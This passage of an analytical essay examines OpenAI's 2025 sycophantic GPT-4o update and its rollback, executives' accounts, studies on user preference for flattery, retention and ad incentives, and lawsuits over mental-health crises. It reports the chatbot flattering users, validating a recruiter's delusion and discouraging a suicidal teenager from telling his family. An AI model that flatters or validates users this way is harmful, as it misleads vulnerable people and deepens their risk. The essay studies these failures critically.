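### How early was "fairly early"?

In July, Chen gave an account more favorable to OpenAI. He said the problem "was flagged just by a small fraction of our power users" and that most people who used the models did not notice it. He also said OpenAI "really picked that out fairly early" and responded with appropriate seriousness.

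The first claim may well be true, though the public complaints were loud. VentureBeat described widespread reports, and the critics included Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023. Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the bug. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and half a million angry people would have been only 0.1% of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise attribute the backlash to OpenAI's most vocal users, and report that the people in the A/B test had liked HH.

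This is much less reassuring than Chen made it sound. If most users did not notice the flattery, or noticed and enjoyed it, OpenAI could not have learned of the problem from their ratings, which were favorable to the update. The company learned of it from a minority who described it in words and posted screenshots.

OpenAI made its first fix about three days after the rollout began and completed the rollback after about five, which is fast for a product of this size. But the expert testers had raised their concerns before the release, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an even earlier sign. In March, Altman and other leaders received a surge of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this brought the new behavior to the company's attention.

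Chen's account starts after the launch and is mostly accurate about what followed. He left out the testers' warning and OpenAI's decision to launch despite it, both of which the company had disclosed in a post two months earlier. A listener who had not read that post would conclude that a subtle fault had slipped through and that an alert company had caught it.

### Back to GG

OpenAI told users they were now getting an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". The Times identified this version as GG, released in late March, and reported that it was sycophantic too. Altman had said so publicly, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. To Vima also reported that OpenAI returned to a March version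 that was still sycophantic.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published soon after the rollback, says instead that OpenAI went back to a GPT-4o model from November 2024. The March version is more likely, because the Times had sources inside the company and the Journal's later report agrees with it. OpenAI's description fits either version, since GG could be more balanced than HH and still flatter people a good deal.

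The choice of GG shows a limit of the software comparison Turley had drawn just before Mayne brought up the incident. Withdrawing an update works well when the previous version was sound. If a fault has built up over several updates, each of which also improved something else, the company must either keep part of the fault or give up the improvements.

HH was also unusually easy to catch. VentureBeat quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, as saying that people were talking about GPT-4o only because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". GG was less blatant, and had been ChatGPT's default model for about a month before HH without causing a comparable outcry. After the rollback it was the default again. Some users had by then become deeply attached to GPT-4o, and others later sued over harms they linked to it.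 OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

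## What Chen and Turley said the rollback taught them

Two months after the rollback, Chen said OpenAI still relied on user feedback, and he blamed sycophancy on balancing it incorrectly. Neither he nor Turley thought the company should listen to its users less. OpenAI had drawn the same lesson in its post of 2 May, where it called feedback critical but said "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

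### Promises about feedback

The May post also promised changes to the way OpenAI approves updates:

- Behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, could block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers, in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
- The judgment of expert testers would count for more in the final decision.
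- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can see only part of what became of this list, and the best evidence concerns the sycophancy tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI mainly concluded that it urgently needed such tests and had to speed up work already under way. Some experts were astonished that it had none, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating, as one would expect if OpenAI had begun testing for sycophancy. But that doesn't show that OpenAI used the tests to decide whether to release a model.

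The Times article doesn't mention an alpha phase or any launch that OpenAI stopped because its experts disliked how a model behaved. This is only weak evidence that neither happened, because an update that never ships leaves little for a reporter to find. For the same reason, the promise to stop such launches is the hardest to check. It is also the most important, because OpenAI had the right warning in April and overruled it, and a new test can't help much if managers overrule its results too.

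OpenAI's record on announcing changes is mixed. In September 2025 Turley responded to "strong reactions to 4o responses" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through. ChatGPT would tell users which model they were talking to if they asked. Turley said the company had mentioned the idea before, but he explained the test only after it had started and users had complained.

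### Do people prefer flattery?

The more people like answers that are bad for them, the more interpretation their feedback needs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

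The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how people who got sycophantic responses differed from those who didn't.

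| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was a model that found fault with the user, and some participants may have just disliked being criticized. But the sycophantic responses in the first experiment needed no special instructions. The researchers took them from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came out months before HH.

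Participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them. People may know this and still not notice the flattery when a chatbot agrees with them. In the version published in *Science* under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants and reached similar conclusions.

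*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral model that offered several perspectives without taking sides. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot were asked to discuss personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. At the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although it spent no less time with other people. These effects are small and may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise.

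In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic style 54.6% of the time, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

This suggests that OpenAI could learn more by asking users whether an answer helped than whether they liked it. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, so a better question would remove only part of the bias, and collecting more ratings would remove none of it. The evidence therefore supports the lesson OpenAI drew and, in particular, giving more weight to expert testers.

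### Coming back and staying on

Mayne pointed out that social media companies earn more from ads the longer people stay on them. He asked how OpenAI weighs pleasing users against being useful to them. Turley replied that ChatGPT is "very utilitarian". People use it to write an email they have been dreading, or to run a data analysis they couldn't do in Excel. As ChatGPT improves, these jobs take fewer exchanges, so people should spend less time on it. He said OpenAI does not optimize for time spent. It cares about long-term retention, because someone who comes back three months later must have found the product valuable.

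Time spent and retention are different measures. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week for a year spends very little time on it but counts as retained throughout, while ten hours of use in one weekend adds a lot of time even if the user never returns and counts as lost. A company that wants retention has no reason to drag out a spreadsheet task, and to that extent Turley is right.

His argument is weaker for personal conversations, where whatever keeps a user talking may also bring them back. According to employees, HH went too far in prolonging conversations, and users were also more likely to return to it each day. Retention figures alone don't show whether a user came back because the advice worked or to hear that they were right.

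Small differences in the return rate also add up quickly. Suppose 90% of each week's users come back the next week, and nobody who leaves returns. After 13 weeks, about 25% of the original users remain. If 92% come back each week, about 34% remain, which is a third more. A product team would be tempted to keep a change with that effect, whatever caused it.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign within three weeks that the appeal of flattery wears off. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt slightly more understood over time. Turley could answer that the appeal might fade later, and that this would show up in three-month retention even if it didn't in daily figures. But OpenAI can't wait three months for the results of every A/B test, and the figure employees remembered from HH's trial was about users returning daily.

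Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told them this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, they write, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company also tracks whether people come back, which it takes as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. Turley made the same argument, which leaves open how OpenAI would recognize unhealthy engagement. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the company had already followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The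 study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. But it is a good reason not to treat every return visit as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The Information reported that Altman later declared a "code red" to speed up improvements to ChatGPT.

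OpenAI's goal of increasing daily users within about three months does not contradict what Turley had told Mayne, since a user who stays for two minutes counts as much as one who stays for five hours. But the goal is less patient than the company he described in July, and OpenAI pursued it at a time when Turley thought the safer model was part of the problem.

### Advertising

The contrast with social media that Mayne assumed in his question has since weakened. In July 2025, more use by people who weren't paying mainly raised OpenAI's costs. The company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion by the end of August and said that this revenue helped support the free tier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more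 than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer. The $3 billion figure is extrapolated from one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so it may not last.

An extra conversation with a free user can now earn OpenAI money. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that interprets what a user wants over several turns, so a longer conversation may also help the company choose ads. Advertisers probably care more about someone choosing a dishwasher than about someone discussing a breakup for four hours, which makes the business closer to search advertising than to a social media feed. But Turley told Mayne,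 "show me the incentive, and I'll show the outcome", and by that standard his reassurance of July 2025 needs an update.

### Publishing the rules

Turley's third lesson was that OpenAI should say openly how it wants its models to behave. He disliked "secret system messages" that try to hack a model into saying or not saying something. With a published Model Spec, a user who objects to an answer can check which of three things has happened:

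1. The model broke the Spec, so the behavior is a bug.
2. The Spec calls for the behavior, so the user knows whom to criticize for the rule.
3. The Spec is too vague to settle the matter, so OpenAI can make it more specific.

HH's flattery in the April update was easy to identify as unintended because the Spec discouraged sycophancy. But that rule had no release test behind it and did not prevent the bug. OpenAI acknowledged in May that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong evaluations.

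Chen gave the example of a harder decision, how the model should respond to a user who holds a false belief. It can reject the belief outright or work with the user to find out what is true, and OpenAI chose the second approach. Mayne asked how hard a model should push back against someone who thinks the world is flat, and what it should do about religion. Turley answered that rational people can disagree about such cases, and that OpenAI can be open about its approach and let users customize it.

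For most mistakes, it makes sense for the model and the user to work toward the truth together. People may listen more readily to a model that takes their reasons seriously, and sometimes the model is wrong. This approach is riskier when the model is inclined to agree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. In a conversation like that, the model is giving the user reasons to hold a belief instead of helping him test it.

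Chen took the same approach to political bias. Mayne mentioned the old complaint that ChatGPT was "woke", which he attributed to training on corporate language, news and academic writing. Chen said it would be bad to play down such concerns. He said the default should be centered, and users should be able to steer it toward more conservative or liberal values, within bounds. He called this a measurement problem at its core.

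OpenAI can measure whether a model treats equivalent questions about two political parties alike, but someone must first decide where the center is. A position on health insurance that looks moderate in Texas may look extreme in Sweden. Publishing the choice doesn't make it neutral, but it has the advantage of letting people argue about it.

Letting users customize ChatGPT is a sensible response to disagreements about politics or tone, but it does little to protect them from sycophancy. OpenAI has since let users choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and users who know they want candor can select it. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice study, most people still preferred the model that agreed with them after trying a neutral and a challenging one. The researchers concluded that offering a choice of styles was unlikely to be enough and that developers would have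 to change the models themselves.

### Reliance, lawsuits and the end of GPT-4o

Turley told Mayne that more people, especially younger ones, were using ChatGPT as a "thought partner" on relationships or work. He thought this was often beneficial but said it "can be harmful as well", and that it was very important to detect the harmful cases and get the model's behavior right. OpenAI had written in May that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That spring, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

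They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. These cases justify concern, but they don't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused or worsened.

The best-known case is Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The Times reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. HH can't have started these conversations, because OpenAI did not release it until 24 April. After his parents sued OpenAI that August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a more general fault than one bad update.

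OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. A year later, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The lawsuits mostly allege product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would spare it the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product and that putting emotional intimacy before safety was a defect in its design. The cases were still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

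One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, announced it and two others in October. According to the complaint, he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the allegations are right, retiring that model did not end the problem. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the attorneys general's claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

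There is better evidence that GPT-5 was an improvement. In October 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. It still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, the weakness OpenAI had admitted after the Raine suit. The MIT lab also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, but it did badly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

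After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Without a comparable estimate for GPT-4o, these figures don't show whether the rates had fallen. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms.

Some users hated GPT-5, the safer model. They found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could allow ChatGPT to be friendlier again. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for a time but retired it the following February. Retiring it counts in Turley's favor, since a company that cared only about bringing users back would have had a reason to keep it.
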